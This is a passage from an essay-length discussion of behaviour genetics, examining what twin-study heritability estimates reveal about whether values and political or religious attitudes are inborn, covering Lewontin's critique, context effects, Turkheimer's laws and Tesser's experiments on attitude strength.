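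Identical twins share a genotype and a town, so they have 4.5 of the 6.75 units of variance in common and correlate at 0.67. Fraternal twins also share a town, but if their genotypes correlate at 0.50, they have 2.25 + 1.125 = 3.375 units in common and correlate at 0.50. The usual formulas give A = 0.33, C = 0.33 and E = 0.33. A third of the variance therefore looks like additive genetic influence, although the genes have no average effect. The formulas count the interaction between genes and shared environment as additive because both kinds of effect correlate at 1 in identical twins and 0.50 in fraternal twins.

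Now suppose that each person meets fair or brutal authorities by chance, regardless of their town or what happens to their twin. Identical twins still have the same genotype, but one may trust the police while the other fears them. Their scores would not correlate in this example, so the estimated heritability would be zero. Twin models count interaction between genes and the unshared environment as part of E. The reaction norms are the same in both cases, but the heritability is 0.33 in the first and 0 in the second.

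Real interactions are rarely this extreme, since most genetic differences presumably have some average effect. But the example suggests another possible reason DNA studies give lower estimates than twin studies. A DNA study that drew unrelated people from both towns would find no link between respect for authority and the variants for fearfulness, because the opposite effects in the two towns would cancel out.

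### Lewontin's argument and the reply

Analysis of variance divides a trait's variance among different causes, and the twin formulas are one version of it. Lewontin argued that it is not an analysis of causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Genes and environments work together like the mortar and the bricks, so nobody can divide one person's trait between them. Researchers instead divide the differences between people, and he thought they had switched to a different question almost without noticing.

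The shares they obtain apply only to the genotypes and environments in the population studied. Lewontin criticized the psychologist Arthur Jensen for explaining environmental variance as the variance that would remain if all genetic variation were removed. Byrnes uses the same thought experiment to explain heritability, but it works only if genes and environment don't interact. If they do, removing genetic variation can make people differ more. If everybody in the two towns had the calm genotype, the variance would fall from 6.75 to 2.25. If everybody had the fearful genotype, the scores would be 8 in one town and 2 in the other, and the variance would rise to 11.25.

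Lewontin allowed that the shares of variance do reflect causes if the reaction norms are parallel, meaning that the gap between any two genotypes is the same in every environment. It then doesn't matter which environments a population contains. Geneticists often assume parallel norms because that is the simplest hypothesis, a preference Lewontin called a prejudice. Another reason is that the assumption is a good first approximation, but he replied that such an approximation holds only near the population's present average. A third is that they have looked for interaction and found little, but he argued that a test in one population, with its limited range of environments, will usually underestimate the interaction across a wider range.

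Behaviour geneticists generally accept that their estimates are local. They reply that they want to know why people in this population differ under current conditions, and that a local estimate answers this. They also don't have to assume that interaction is absent, because they can fit the twin model separately to people in different environments and see whether the estimates differ. Verhulst and Hatemi pointed out that twin researchers already do this. Lewontin also has critics on his own side. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate the effects of a variety or a place from the factors that researchers could measure there. For example, researchers could know that people in one town respect authority more without knowing that fair policing is the reason.

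Lewontin ended by proposing "that we stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". That goes too far, but the geneticists' reply concedes that heritability estimates are local, which is the point most relevant to inborn values. The claim that genes specify our values is about what a genome would produce across many environments, and a local estimate covers only the environments found in one population.

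### The same genes and a different heritability

Heritability would depend on the population even if every reaction norm were parallel, because it is genetic variance divided by total variance, which includes environmental variance. In the running example, respect for authority has a genetic variance of 0.4 and an environmental variance of 0.6, which covers both C and E. Two other countries could have the same gene variants with the same effects but differ in how much their environments vary, with homes, schools and churches nearly uniform in one and ranging from very strict to very permissive in the other.

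| Country | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Uniform upbringing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Very mixed upbringing | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.20 |

The genes have the same effect in all three countries. A highly heritable value may therefore be one that a society teaches to everybody in much the same way. It may also be one that researchers measured well, since a better questionnaire reduces measurement error, which is counted as environmental variance.

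Culture keeps changing this variance. In *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022) argue that how fast a culture produces and spreads new ideas affects heritability estimates. They predict that heritability will differ between societies, between social classes in some societies but not in others, and over the life course. The table shows how this could work in a simple case. When a new idea about raising children has reached some homes and not others, environmental variance rises and heritability falls toward 0.20. Once the idea has reached every home, variance shrinks and heritability rises again, perhaps within a few decades and without any genetic change.

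A change in environment can raise or lower heritability. Freese (2006) describes how medical advances could lower the heritability of a health outcome by weakening its direct biological causes, but also raise it, because genes affect the psychological traits and social circumstances that determine who benefits fully from a treatment. New freedoms might do the same for values, by removing one reason why people differ and giving their temperaments more influence. Shuker and Dickins (2022), in *Measuring heritability*, agree with Uchiyama and colleagues that culture affects the estimates, but object that it is never plausible to aim for heritabilities that generalise.

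### Studies that compare contexts

Twin researchers have tested whether heritability changes with context. The best-known test for anything close to values looked at religious upbringing. Boomsma, de Geus and colleagues (1999), in *A religious upbringing reduces the influence of genetic factors on disinhibition*, surveyed 1,967 pairs of Dutch twins with an average age of about 18. Disinhibition is a liking for wild parties, drinking and sexual variety. The scale partly measures values, since one item is that people should have considerable sexual experience before marriage. The researchers compared 945 pairs in which both twins reported a religious upbringing with 837 in which neither did.

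Among young men without a religious upbringing, identical twins correlated at 0.62 and fraternal twins at 0.35. Among young men with a religious upbringing, both kinds of twins correlated at 0.62. The estimated genetic share was 49% without a religious upbringing and 0% with one, while the estimated share for the common environment was 11% without and 62% with. For young women, the genetic share was 61% without a religious upbringing and 37% with one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

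For the men, a gap this large would arise by chance in slightly more than one in a hundred such studies. But the comparison rests on about 125 fraternal pairs in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for the non-religious men's genetic share runs from 14% to 69%. Denomination explains a small part of the large shared environment among religious men, since the group includes both Calvinist homes and more relaxed Catholic ones, which would make twins in the same family more alike. Denomination was associated with disinhibition but accounted for only about 3% of the variance among religious men, so most of the shared environment must come from something else.

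Two other studies from the same Dutch register found similar effects on other traits, though not in the same pattern. Willemsen and Boomsma (2007), in *Religious Upbringing and Neuroticism in Dutch Twin Families*, studied 4,369 twins and 1,304 of their siblings, all aged 25 or over. Genetic differences accounted for 41% of the variance in neuroticism among those with a religious upbringing and 55% among those without. The classification was rough, because in 36% of the families where the children reported no religious upbringing and the parents also answered, both parents reported a religious affiliation. *The Influence of Religion on Alcohol Use Initiation* (1999) found that the shared environment accounted for 88% of the variance in starting to drink among religious young women and 54% among other young women, but found no significant difference among young men. For disinhibition, the significant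 difference was among men, not women. All three studies suggest that genetic differences matter less among people with a religious upbringing, but a real effect would be unlikely to appear in women for one trait and in men for another. A replication in another country would be stronger evidence than further results from the same register.

Boomsma and colleagues also found that genes had no detectable influence on religion itself. Twins' reports of their upbringing, affiliation and churchgoing correlated above 0.9 for both identical and fraternal pairs. Studies of adults in America and Australia had found some genetic influence, including a heritability of 25% for church attendance. The Dutch twins were young and mostly too close to their parents' homes to have chosen for themselves, which could explain the difference. But Boomsma and colleagues also point to Dutch society, where children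 went to Catholic, Protestant or public schools from the age of four, and sports clubs, newspapers, hospitals and housing associations were divided along the same lines. In a society organised this way, a young person's temperament has little influence on church membership. Eaves (2008) also reports almost no genetic influence on adults' religious affiliation, although family members resemble each other strongly.

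Estimates of the heritability of American party identification differ between the late 1980s and 2008. Hatemi and colleagues analysed a survey from the late 1980s and found that genes accounted for only 10–13% of the variance in party identification. Alford and colleagues also estimated a smaller genetic role in party identification than in ideology. *The Importance of Context in the Genetic Transmission of U.S. Party Identification* (2015), however, found that party identification was heritable in Minnesota twins around the 2008 election, and that it overlapped genetically with ideology. The proposed explanation is polarisation. In the 1980s there were still many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, so a conservative temperament did not determine which party a person joined.

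The arithmetic makes this plausible. If ideology is 40% heritable and correlates with party at 0.3, and genes affect party only through ideology, the heritability of party is 0.3² × 0.40, or about 4%. If the parties sort by ideology until the correlation is 0.7, it rises to about 20%. This would be a clear case of the by-product reading, since no gene could relate to the Republican Party in particular. The evidence is weaker than the arithmetic because it comes from different twins in different places who answered different surveys, and data from Minnesota alone cannot show how the rest of the country changed.

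Pete Hatemi looked for faster changes in *The Influence of Major Life Events on Economic Attitudes* (2013), a twin study of people who had lost a job or suffered a financial loss. Financial trouble changed the shares of variance associated with genes and with environments in attitudes to unions, immigration, capitalism, socialism and property tax. In *Guest Post by Pete Hatemi*, a summary for the journal's website, he writes that it effectively abolished genetic influence on attitudes to immigration and unions but increased it for taxation. After two years, most of the attitudes were still different, but the genetic and environmental shares had returned to their earlier levels. He takes this to mean that standard twin estimates are a good baseline for ordinary times.

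That may be right, but the pattern needs to be replicated in another sample before anyone relies on it. Only a minority of twins lose their jobs in any period, so such comparisons tend to involve small groups, and chance could easily make the estimated genetic share rise for some attitudes and fall for others.

Evidence that context matters also comes from outside twin research. *Like parent, like child*, published in the Journal of Politics, uses data on more than 10,000 adoptees and both their biological and adoptive parents. Factors before birth accounted for a third of the similarity between parents and children in whether they voted, and factors after birth for two-thirds. The balance varied greatly with the children's age and living conditions, and with how consistent the parents' example was. However, voting is a behaviour rather than an attitude, and the factors before birth include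 conditions in the womb as well as genes.

Heritability estimates sometimes differ because studies measure the same value in different ways. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found next to no genetic influence on trust in a population-based sample of 1,012 people. *The Heritability of Trust and Trustworthiness Depends on the Measure of Trust* then tested the same 1,120 twins in four ways, including questionnaires and games for real rewards, and obtained heritabilities from 0% to 37%. When estimates for a value differ between two countries, the first thing to check is whether the researchers measured it in the same way.

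Heritability also seems fairly stable across some countries. Hatemi reports that samples from the United States, Australia, Denmark, Sweden and Hungary together implied that about half of the differences in political attitudes within a society were associated with genetic differences. If that holds up, the size of the genetic share depends less on context among such societies than Lewontin's fruit flies might suggest. But the same variants need not push people toward the same opinions in Hungary and Australia.

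### Fast change in a heritable attitude

About 27% of American adults supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, and about 70% did by the early 2020s. Gene frequencies hardly change in 25 years, and many of the same people were alive both times. Yet the attitude could have been 40% heritable at both dates.

Heritability depends on how far people are from the average of their own time, and those distances don't change when everybody shifts by the same amount. Suppose that support for same-sex marriage follows a bell curve and that people answer "yes" above a certain cut-off. For the share answering "yes" to rise from 27% to 70%, average support must rise by about 1.1 standard deviations. If everybody moves by that amount, the twin correlations stay at 0.60 and 0.40, and the heritability stays at 0.40. A woman who was more supportive than 60% of adults would have answered "no" in 1996 and "yes"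 25 years later, with the same genes and the same rank.

Her genome therefore cannot have fixed her answer, though it may have influenced where she stood relative to others. The real shift was surely less uniform than this, and the heritability may have changed with it. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* reports on research that followed changes in general ideology, not this one attitude. The research found no evidence that genes contributed to those changes. Environments that twins shared accounted for the changes in social ideology, and both shared and unshared environments accounted for the changes in economic ideology.

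### Differences between groups

The adults of 1996 and those of the early 2020s can also be treated as two groups. Within each, 40% of the variance might be associated with genetic differences, while the large gap between the groups is almost entirely environmental. The same could be true of two countries, churches or social classes in the same period. Heritability within groups therefore gives no information about why the groups differ.

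An argument over race made this point famous. In 1969 Jensen argued that because IQ was about 80% heritable, the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans was too large for environmental differences to explain. Lewontin wrote against such reasoning in 1970 and 1974, as Shen and Feldman (2022) recount in *Diversity and its causes*, their review of his long opposition to biological determinism.

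Jensen reasoned that if the heritability is 0.80, environments account for 0.20 of the variance, so one environmental standard deviation is worth √0.20, or about 0.45 standard deviations of the trait. A gap of 1.1 standard deviations would then need the average environments of the two groups to be about 2.5 environmental standard deviations apart, which seems large. But this assumes that the groups differ in the same environmental factors that vary within them. Opinion on same-sex marriage shows how that assumption can fail. Court rulings, television and the growing number of openly gay relatives and colleagues reached almost the whole country, so they would have explained little of the variation in any one year, and even a heritability of 0.80 would not have made the change in opinion genetic.

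Groups can also differ in their means but not in their heritabilities. *Are Attitudes Towards Economic Risk Heritable?*, an Australian twin study, found that women were more averse to risk than men but found no difference between the sexes in heritability, which was about 20% overall. Genes may still play a part in a particular difference between groups, but finding out would take other evidence.

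### Similar responses and supplied content

In the second part of his critique of political twin studies, which Verhulst and Hatemi answered, Shultziner argued that the environment determines the content of what identical twins come to share, and that this content is completely malleable. Identical twins might both become ardent believers in one society and ardent revolutionaries in another. Researchers would find the conviction heritable in both societies.

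This fails as an objection to twin studies, for the reason Verhulst and Hatemi gave. It is much better as an account of what heritability leaves open, and it closely matches the sensitivity reading. For example, identical twins with the fearful genotype are equally alike in both towns, but they both revere the authorities in the first and both despise them in the second.

"Completely malleable" is harder to defend. It implies that a society could teach any content to any kind of person equally well, and a twin study in one society cannot test this, for the same reason that it cannot test whether genes specify values. In some societies, it may be easy to teach anxious people to value order and hard to teach them to value danger. Anxious people would then value order more than calm people do in most societies and less in only a few unusual ones, so their reaction norm would slope but seldom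 cross that of calm people. Hatemi rejects the idea that particular genes are "for" being liberal or conservative, and thinks genetic differences give people an initial inclination through thought, emotion and hormones. He and Shultziner therefore disagree largely about how strongly this inclination restricts which opinions a person finds attractive. Testing the same DNA variants in several countries would help settle this.

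## Why almost everything is heritable and how little that explains

Twin studies find some heritability in nearly every trait and population they examine. In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), the psychologist Turkheimer made this the first law: "All human behavioral traits are heritable."

Plomin, DeFries and colleagues (2016) put the same finding first in *Top 10 Replicated Findings From Behavioral Genetics*. Their examples include political beliefs, religiosity, altruism and food preferences, and they could not name one exception among traits measured reliably in large enough samples. Saying that all such traits are heritable is probably a little too strong, since Boomsma and colleagues found no genetic influence on religious affiliation in young Dutch twins, and one study of trust found next to none. But exceptions are rare enough that nobody should be surprised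 that a value is heritable. If Turkheimer's explanation for this is right, a value's heritability is also very weak evidence about where the value comes from.

### Heritability without a dedicated mechanism

Take an outcome that nobody thinks is inborn, such as owning a motorbike. It depends on how much a person enjoys speed, how much they earn, how easily a worried parent can talk them out of things, and which friends they have. Turkheimer makes his argument about divorce, in passages from his 2024 book that the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, an interview with him. Applied to any outcome, it goes roughly like this:

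1. What people end up doing or believing depends on a great many of their traits, at many points in their lives.
2. Genetic differences affect nearly all of those traits.
3. The more alike two people are genetically, the more alike they tend to be in those traits, and so the more likely they are to end up in similar places.

Identical twins should therefore match in whether they own a motorbike more often than fraternal twins do, even though no gene is specific to motorbikes.

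The first premise is hard to doubt. The second is an empirical claim with good support. In a study that Plomin and colleagues describe, DeFries and others bred mice for high or low activity in an open arena. If only a few genes had mattered, the lines would have stopped diverging after a few generations, but they were still diverging after 30, when the active mice were on average 30 times as active as the others. In humans, a DNA study of 20,000 people would almost certainly detect any common variant that accounted for 1% of the variance in a trait, and much larger studies have found effects far smaller than that. *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics* (Chabris, Lee and colleagues, 2015) proposes as a law that a typical behavioural trait is associated with very many variants, each accounting for a very small percentage of the variability.

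An outcome can be substantially heritable because many heritable traits each affect it slightly. Suppose that ten unrelated traits each account for 6% of the variance in an outcome, and that each trait is 50% heritable. The heritability of the outcome is then 10 × 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.30, about the average that Polderman and colleagues reported for social values. If 1,000 variants contribute equally to each trait, each variant accounts for about 0.003% of the variance in the outcome. The outcome's heritability then comes from 10,000 variants that have nothing in common except that each affects one of the ten traits.

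A trait can have a heritability of 0.30 with or without a dedicated mechanism. Heritability is the usual reason for suspecting that a value has such a mechanism, but finding 0.30 is no evidence for one, though it doesn't rule one out.

The heritability of almost everything does not make genes more important than experience. Turkheimer imagines a world with "identical environmental twins", pairs of people whose experiences matched moment by moment, and other pairs who shared exactly half of their experiences. Researchers comparing the two kinds of pairs would presumably find environmental influence on everything but learn almost nothing about how any experience worked. In the real world, Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that measured differences in siblings' experiences to explain why siblings turn out differently. The typical study accounted for less than 2% of the variance,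 although about half of the variance was attributed to neither genes nor the shared home.

### Weak and strong genetic explanation

In *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later*, a reply to Plomin and colleagues, Turkheimer (2016) describes a weak genetic explanation as the observation that genetic differences between people are correlated, one way or another, with differences in what they do. For example, some people are more likely than others from birth to become pianists, but this doesn't mean that they have more talent for the piano or that there is a genetic mechanism of piano playing for scientists to discover.

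A strong genetic explanation traces a difference to a specific genetic mechanism. For example, a mutation in a single gene causes both the dementia and the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease, which explains why they occur together. Strong explanations can also involve many genes. Divorce would have one if a countable network of genes had known effects on the brain that eventually compelled people to leave their marriages. Such a finding would make divorce look more like a disease than a decision, and Turkheimer says it would amaze us.

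He thinks the phrase "genetic influence", which Plomin and colleagues use 38 times, blurs this distinction. If cities with similar populations also had similar crime rates, somebody could call this "demographic influence" on crime without learning how crime comes about. He would rather state the first law as a correlation: the more closely two people are related genetically, the more alike they are in any trait.

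In the 2024 book he calls the two situations *outcome heritability* and *essence heritability*. Outcome heritability is the statistical result of thousands of genes having small effects on people through complicated paths, and it doesn't require the outcome to be represented anywhere in the genome. Essence heritability is the kind found in Huntington's disease, where a recognisable genetic system corresponds to the trait. He thinks people assumed all heritability was of this second kind until research on behaviour showed otherwise.

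If genes specified a value, it would have essence heritability. On the by-product reading, it has only outcome heritability. The sensitivity reading is harder to classify because it may involve both at different steps. For example, genes might affect fearfulness through a few identifiable brain systems, which would give it essence heritability. Respect for authority, which grows out of that fear in some homes but not others, would have only outcome heritability.

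Aftab raises a related objection with Turkheimer, crediting it to Kenneth Kendler, Carl Craver and others. They expect genetic influences to vary in coherence, with Huntington's disease at one end, divorce at the other, and some conditions in between that have clusters of discoverable mechanisms. Turkheimer agrees this is plausible but says it has always worked better in theory than in practice, and that the behavioural sciences have few good examples. His description of the record so far is fair, but a temperamental trait could still be more coherent than the values that develop from it.

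### Attitudes to things evolution never met

Attitudes to recent inventions can test whether an attitude needs a dedicated mechanism to be heritable. Natural selection cannot have given anybody genes for an opinion about something that did not exist, so if such a mechanism were needed, these attitudes should not be heritable at all. If a collection of ordinary traits is enough, they should be about as heritable as other attitudes.

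Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, carried out what they believe is the first twin study of negative attitudes to AI agents, meaning robots, voice assistants and other systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. They questioned 98 identical and 64 same-sex fraternal pairs from the Beijing Twin Study, aged 25 to 35. They reported heritabilities for four attitudes:

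| Attitude | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Reported heritability | p-value for a model without genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and unease around robots | 0.42 | 0.30 | 27% | 0.593 |
| Worry about what robots do to society | 0.49 | 0.24 | 32% | 0.269 |
| Fear of AI escaping human control | 0.43 | 0.09 | 28% | 0.105 |
| Affinity toward robots | 0.67 | 0.38 | 49% | 0.054 |

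These estimates look much like those for religious and political attitudes, but the last column is a reason for caution. Its p-values test whether a model with only shared and unshared environments fits significantly worse than the full model. None of the four is below 0.05, so the data do not rule out that family environment alone made the twins alike. Tan and colleagues preferred models with genes and no shared environment, which fitted slightly better once simplicity is taken into account. Such models attribute all of the twins' resemblance to genes. For unease around robots, the full model had split this resemblance into 16% for genes and 10% for shared environment.

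The range of 27–49% also leaves out anxieties about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and humanlike machines, which looked less heritable. The researchers did not estimate heritabilities for these three because identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins in any of them. In two, fraternal twins were more alike. With so few pairs, chance could explain either result, so the study neither confirms the first law for AI nor counts against it. It mainly suggests that heritabilities of the usual size are possible for attitudes that no genome could specify.

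Tan and colleagues also looked for inherited traits that might lie behind the attitudes. They reported a heritability of 44% for victim sensitivity, a readiness to notice and resent being treated unfairly. They also measured moral preferences with a questionnaire on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Only the preference for authority showed clear enough genetic influence to study further, with a heritability of 23%.

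People who were quick to feel like victims were slightly more uneasy around robots (r = 0.15), and the estimated genetic correlation between the two traits was 0.30. People who valued authority were more afraid of AI escaping human control (r = 0.23), with an estimated genetic correlation of 0.46, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.00. Tan and colleagues suggest that both traits belong to an evolved system for detecting threats, which reacts to AI as it would to a group of outsiders.

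Perhaps it does, but the overlaps are small. Squaring the genetic correlations shows that victim sensitivity shares about 9% of the genetic variance in unease around robots, and the preference for authority shares about 21% of the genetic variance in the fear of AI escaping control. Most of the genetic influence on both attitudes therefore comes from something the study did not measure, perhaps income, confidence with gadgets, general gloominess or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic effects may reflect a general negativity that has little to do with AI.

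Nobody would say that this remainder is specific to opinions about robots, and that is a reason to be just as cautious about assuming that an unexplained remainder in respect for authority is specific to that value.

In a 1990 adoption study, Plomin and others reported that genes had some influence on how much television young children watched.

Even things that happen to people are heritable on average. Plomin and colleagues cite a review by Kendler and Jessica Baker of 35 measures of the environment, such as parenting and social support, whose average heritability was 0.27. That is not far below the 0.31 for social values. The exceptions fit Turkheimer's explanation well. Events that people can partly control, such as financial problems, show genetic influence, while events they cannot control, such as the death of a spouse, show no statistically significant genetic influence. If an outcome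 doesn't depend on people's traits, genetic similarity can't make them more alike in that outcome. Turkheimer's account can therefore predict where heritability will be absent, which partly answers the complaint that it would fit any result.

### Whether the size of an estimate matters

Plomin and colleagues think that sceptics undervalue these findings. They point out that many famous results in psychology failed when other researchers repeated the studies, while the main findings of behaviour genetics have held up for decades. They also think it matters whether a heritability is 5%, 50% or 95%, because a heritability near 100% would mean that the environmental differences now found in a population have no effect on the trait.

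Turkheimer replies that behavioural traits do not have heritabilities of 5% or 95%, so the practical question is whether a difference between 35% and 65% means anything. He says that researchers spent 50 years trying to establish which personality traits were the most heritable before they gave up. Plomin and colleagues leave such differences off their list because the evidence for them has not replicated well enough. Turkheimer also thinks the robust findings replicate because they are so general, like the finding that older children do better than younger ones on every test.

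Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, argues that the size of heritability estimates matters, using Turkheimer's own example of a deacon who adopts a gangster's son. Turkheimer grants that the boy is more likely to turn to crime than the deacon's own child would be. Morris adds, correctly, that the more heritable criminality is, the more the deacon has to worry about. If both biological parents were one standard deviation above average in respect for authority, a child they gave up at birth would be expected to score about 0.40 standard deviations above average when the heritability is 0.40, and 0.05 when it is 0.05 (assuming additive effects and an average adoptive home). An adoption agency could make that prediction without knowing how the genes work.

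Researchers who study parenting need the estimates for a similar reason. Children whose parents speak to them in complex sentences may do better at school, but the parents also gave them their genes, which could explain the link. Turkheimer calls this lesson the most lasting contribution of behaviour genetics, so he and his critics agree on it. He also asks not to be cited in support of Joseph, who rejects twin studies altogether.

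Morris's second objection is that the first law was not inevitable. Every trait needs genes to develop, but *differences* in a trait need not go along with genetic differences, since people's behaviour might have differed for environmental reasons alone. Turkheimer has called it a "banal tautology" that all behaviour is based in the genotype, but elsewhere he describes universal heritability as an astounding fact. Morris points out that the law cannot be both banal and astounding.

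He has found a real inconsistency in wording, but it doesn't undermine the argument about motorbikes. The second premise was an empirical discovery. Once researchers had found that ordinary traits like fearfulness, talkativeness and skill at school are heritable, they could predict that almost everything those traits influence would be heritable too. Morris himself thinks evolution made some genetic influence on behaviour likely, and says the surprising part is how large it usually is.

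An estimate near zero can therefore be more informative than one near 0.40, because it is unexpected. The Dutch finding on religious affiliation, for example, drew attention to how Dutch society was organised. A near-zero estimate can also mean that everybody has the trait, as with having two arms. Morris objects to that example, saying that people who ask how genetic a trait is always have in mind a population in which it varies, and that having two arms seems genetic because other species have different numbers of limbs. That is often what people mean, but someone who asks whether values are inborn may also be asking about values that all humans share.

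### Whether overlap between traits points to a mechanism

Studies of which traits share genetic influences seem to tell us more than a list of heritabilities can. Plomin and colleagues report that whenever two behavioural traits are correlated, genes account for a substantial part of the correlation. Among more than 5,000 pairs of 12-year-old twins, genes accounted for 53–65% of the correlations between intelligence, reading, mathematics and language. A review of 35 twin and family studies confirmed that anxiety and depression go together entirely for genetic reasons, which Plomin and colleagues take to mean that they are genetically one disorder.

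Turkheimer agrees that traits share genetic influences, but says the pattern of sharing usually matches how the traits themselves correlate. He calls this the phenotypic null hypothesis (a phenotype is any observed trait). Personality differences fall into five broad groups, and the same five groups appear when researchers analyse only the genetic part of those differences or only the environmental part. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are related but distinguishable, and so are their genetic influences. In such cases the genetic analysis adds no new explanation.

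Couples can also create genetic overlap between traits. Sasha Gusev's *Book Review* of Turkheimer's 2024 book describes work by Border and colleagues (2022) on people who marry partners with a different but related trait. If devout people tend to marry conservative people, their children inherit variants for both, and over generations the two sets of variants tend to occur together in the population even if no variant affects both traits. Border and colleagues found that such matching may explain a large part of the genetic correlations between many traits. This is a particular problem for political and religious values, because couples match strongly on them. Overlaps between values and temperament are probably less affected, since partners are hardly alike in personality, but researchers would need to check.

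DNA studies have not yet turned weak explanations into strong ones. Turkheimer predicted in 2000 that associations between individual genes and complex behaviour would be small, would change unpredictably between studies and would not add up to a coherent theory. The first three variants that researchers linked to years of schooling each accounted for about 0.02% of the variance. Morris thinks that recent large studies have proved Turkheimer wrong. Gusev, who runs such studies, says that the associations clearly do replicate, but that for many behavioural traits this is partly because British and American samples have the same biases. One study that corrected for these biases reduced the estimated heritability of education from common variants from about 12% to 4%. So Turkheimer was wrong about replication, but so far the associations have not added up to a coherent theory.

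Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, is much more hopeful, because scores that combine thousands of variants can predict some differences in behaviour from early in life. Such predictions would be equally possible under outcome heritability.

### Turkheimer's view of agency

Morris suspects that Turkheimer's doubts about genetics come less from the evidence than from worry about free will. In a 2011 article Turkheimer wrote that "the nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will". He meant that the variance left over after accounting for genes and the shared home could measure how much control people have over a trait. Morris calls this "free-will-by-subtraction" and argues that it fails.

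The running example shows why. In that population, 40% of the variance in respect for authority lies outside genes and the shared home. Half of this may be measurement error, which Turkheimer agrees is not freedom. Some of the rest comes from illnesses, accidents and other events that neither twin chose. Morris also points out that judging responsibility by this leftover variance would imply that people are more responsible for their sexual orientation than for their crimes. He thinks all behaviour has causes, whether or not scientists have identified them, and that people are responsible when they can respond to ordinary incentives such as praise, blame and punishment.

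Morris seems right that the leftover variance is a poor measure of freedom. His suspicion about motives also has some support, since Turkheimer tells Aftab that the failure to find specific causes is "a bulwark against determinism". But the argument that complicated outcomes will be heritable does not depend on any premise about free will, so someone who agrees with Morris about responsibility can accept it. Morris also agrees with Turkheimer that high heritability does not make people less free. A person who is devout partly because of inherited timidity may have thought about faith as carefully as anyone else.

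### The three readings after the first law

Suppose a reader who has not seen any twin data thinks there is a 10% chance that genetic differences specify who respects authority. She then learns that respect for authority is 40% heritable. Specification, sensitivity and by-product could each produce that figure, so her estimate should stay close to 10% unless she thinks a figure around 40% is much more likely under one of these explanations than the others. Learning that kindness, thrift and patriotism are also heritable should not change her estimate much either, because she already had reason to expect that.

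Her 10% should change much only after tests for which the readings predict different results, such as comparing the same variants across countries or measuring fearfulness in infancy.

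## Heritability and the strength of attitudes

If genes built certain attitudes into people, we might expect those attitudes to be unusually hard to change. In 1993 the psychologist Abraham Tesser made a similar argument, that people hold more heritable attitudes more strongly. In his account, people answer questions about these attitudes faster, are more resistant to pressure to change them, and care more whether others share them.

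Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts and has an impact. According to the paper *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a lasting attitude is stable over time and resists pressure, and an attitude with impact affects what people do and how they process information about the topic.

### Tesser's experiments

Tesser took his heritability estimates from a British study by Eaves, Eysenck and Martin, who had data from more than 400 identical and 300 fraternal twin pairs. Their estimates for 60 attitude items ranged from 0.10 to 0.63. Tesser then gave some of these items to people who weren't twins. Schwab (2014) summarises the results in *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes*. Participants responded faster to the more heritable items. When they rated other people as possible friends, romantic partners or spouses, they preferred those who agreed with them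 on highly heritable items. When Tesser gave them false information about how everybody else had answered, they moved less toward the supposed norm on those items.

According to Schwab, Tesser considered a strong link between specific genes and attitudes highly unlikely, and suggested that genes influence attitudes through the senses, body chemistry, intelligence, temperament and how easily people learn from reward and punishment. He explained the strength of heritable attitudes by "niche building", in which people arrange their social lives to protect attitudes that have a biological basis. A man who finds disorder upsetting might choose friends who respect the police and avoid people who mock them, but not care whether his friends like crossword puzzles. Niche building is active gene-environment correlation, with the added claim that people do more of it for some attitudes than for others.

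Tesser and Crelia (1994), in *Attitude heritability and attitude reinforcement*, tested whether agreement is more rewarding when the attitude is heritable. They gave 110 people up to 50 trials, each with four options. Each option consistently led to an answer that either matched or opposed the participant's own view on an attitude of either high or low heritability. If agreement is rewarding, people should learn to pick the options that lead to it, and more readily for highly heritable attitudes. They used two sets of attitudes and found only mixed support.

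Crelia and Tesser (1996) repeated the experiment with 40 people and items from two questionnaires on political conservatism, and found more consistent support. This is mildly encouraging, but their sample was about a third the size of the original, and smaller samples are more likely to give a clear result by chance.

In *Attitude heritability, attitude change and physiological responsivity* (1998), Tesser, Whitaker and colleagues had 34 people write essays that contradicted their own views. Earlier research had found that people who feel they chose freely to argue against their own position often move toward the one they argued for. The researchers therefore gave some participants a lot of choice about writing the essay and others little. Participants changed their highly heritable attitudes less than their less heritable ones. For highly heritable attitudes, greater change went with more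 sweating and a faster heart rate. There was no such link for less heritable attitudes.

The bodily reactions fit the idea that people find it stressful to give up a heritable attitude. But if the researchers divided the participants evenly, they tested only 17 people on each type of attitude. A correlation in a group of 17 has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so finding a significant correlation in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

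### Group discussions

In 2002 Martin Bourgeois extended Tesser's idea from individuals to groups. When people talk to each other, their opinions usually become more alike and minority views become rarer. Bourgeois found less of this change for highly heritable attitudes in small discussion groups. Students in campus housing also resembled their neighbours less in these attitudes than in less heritable ones.

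Schwab tried to replicate the discussion experiment with different attitudes and more recent heritability estimates. He put 96 psychology students into groups of three. Each group spent six minutes discussing a topic on which attitudes are highly heritable (such as the death penalty, abortion, open-door immigration or voluntary euthanasia) and six minutes discussing one on which they are less heritable (such as easy access to birth control, or castration as a punishment for sex crimes). The students rated their attitudes from −3 to 3 before and after.

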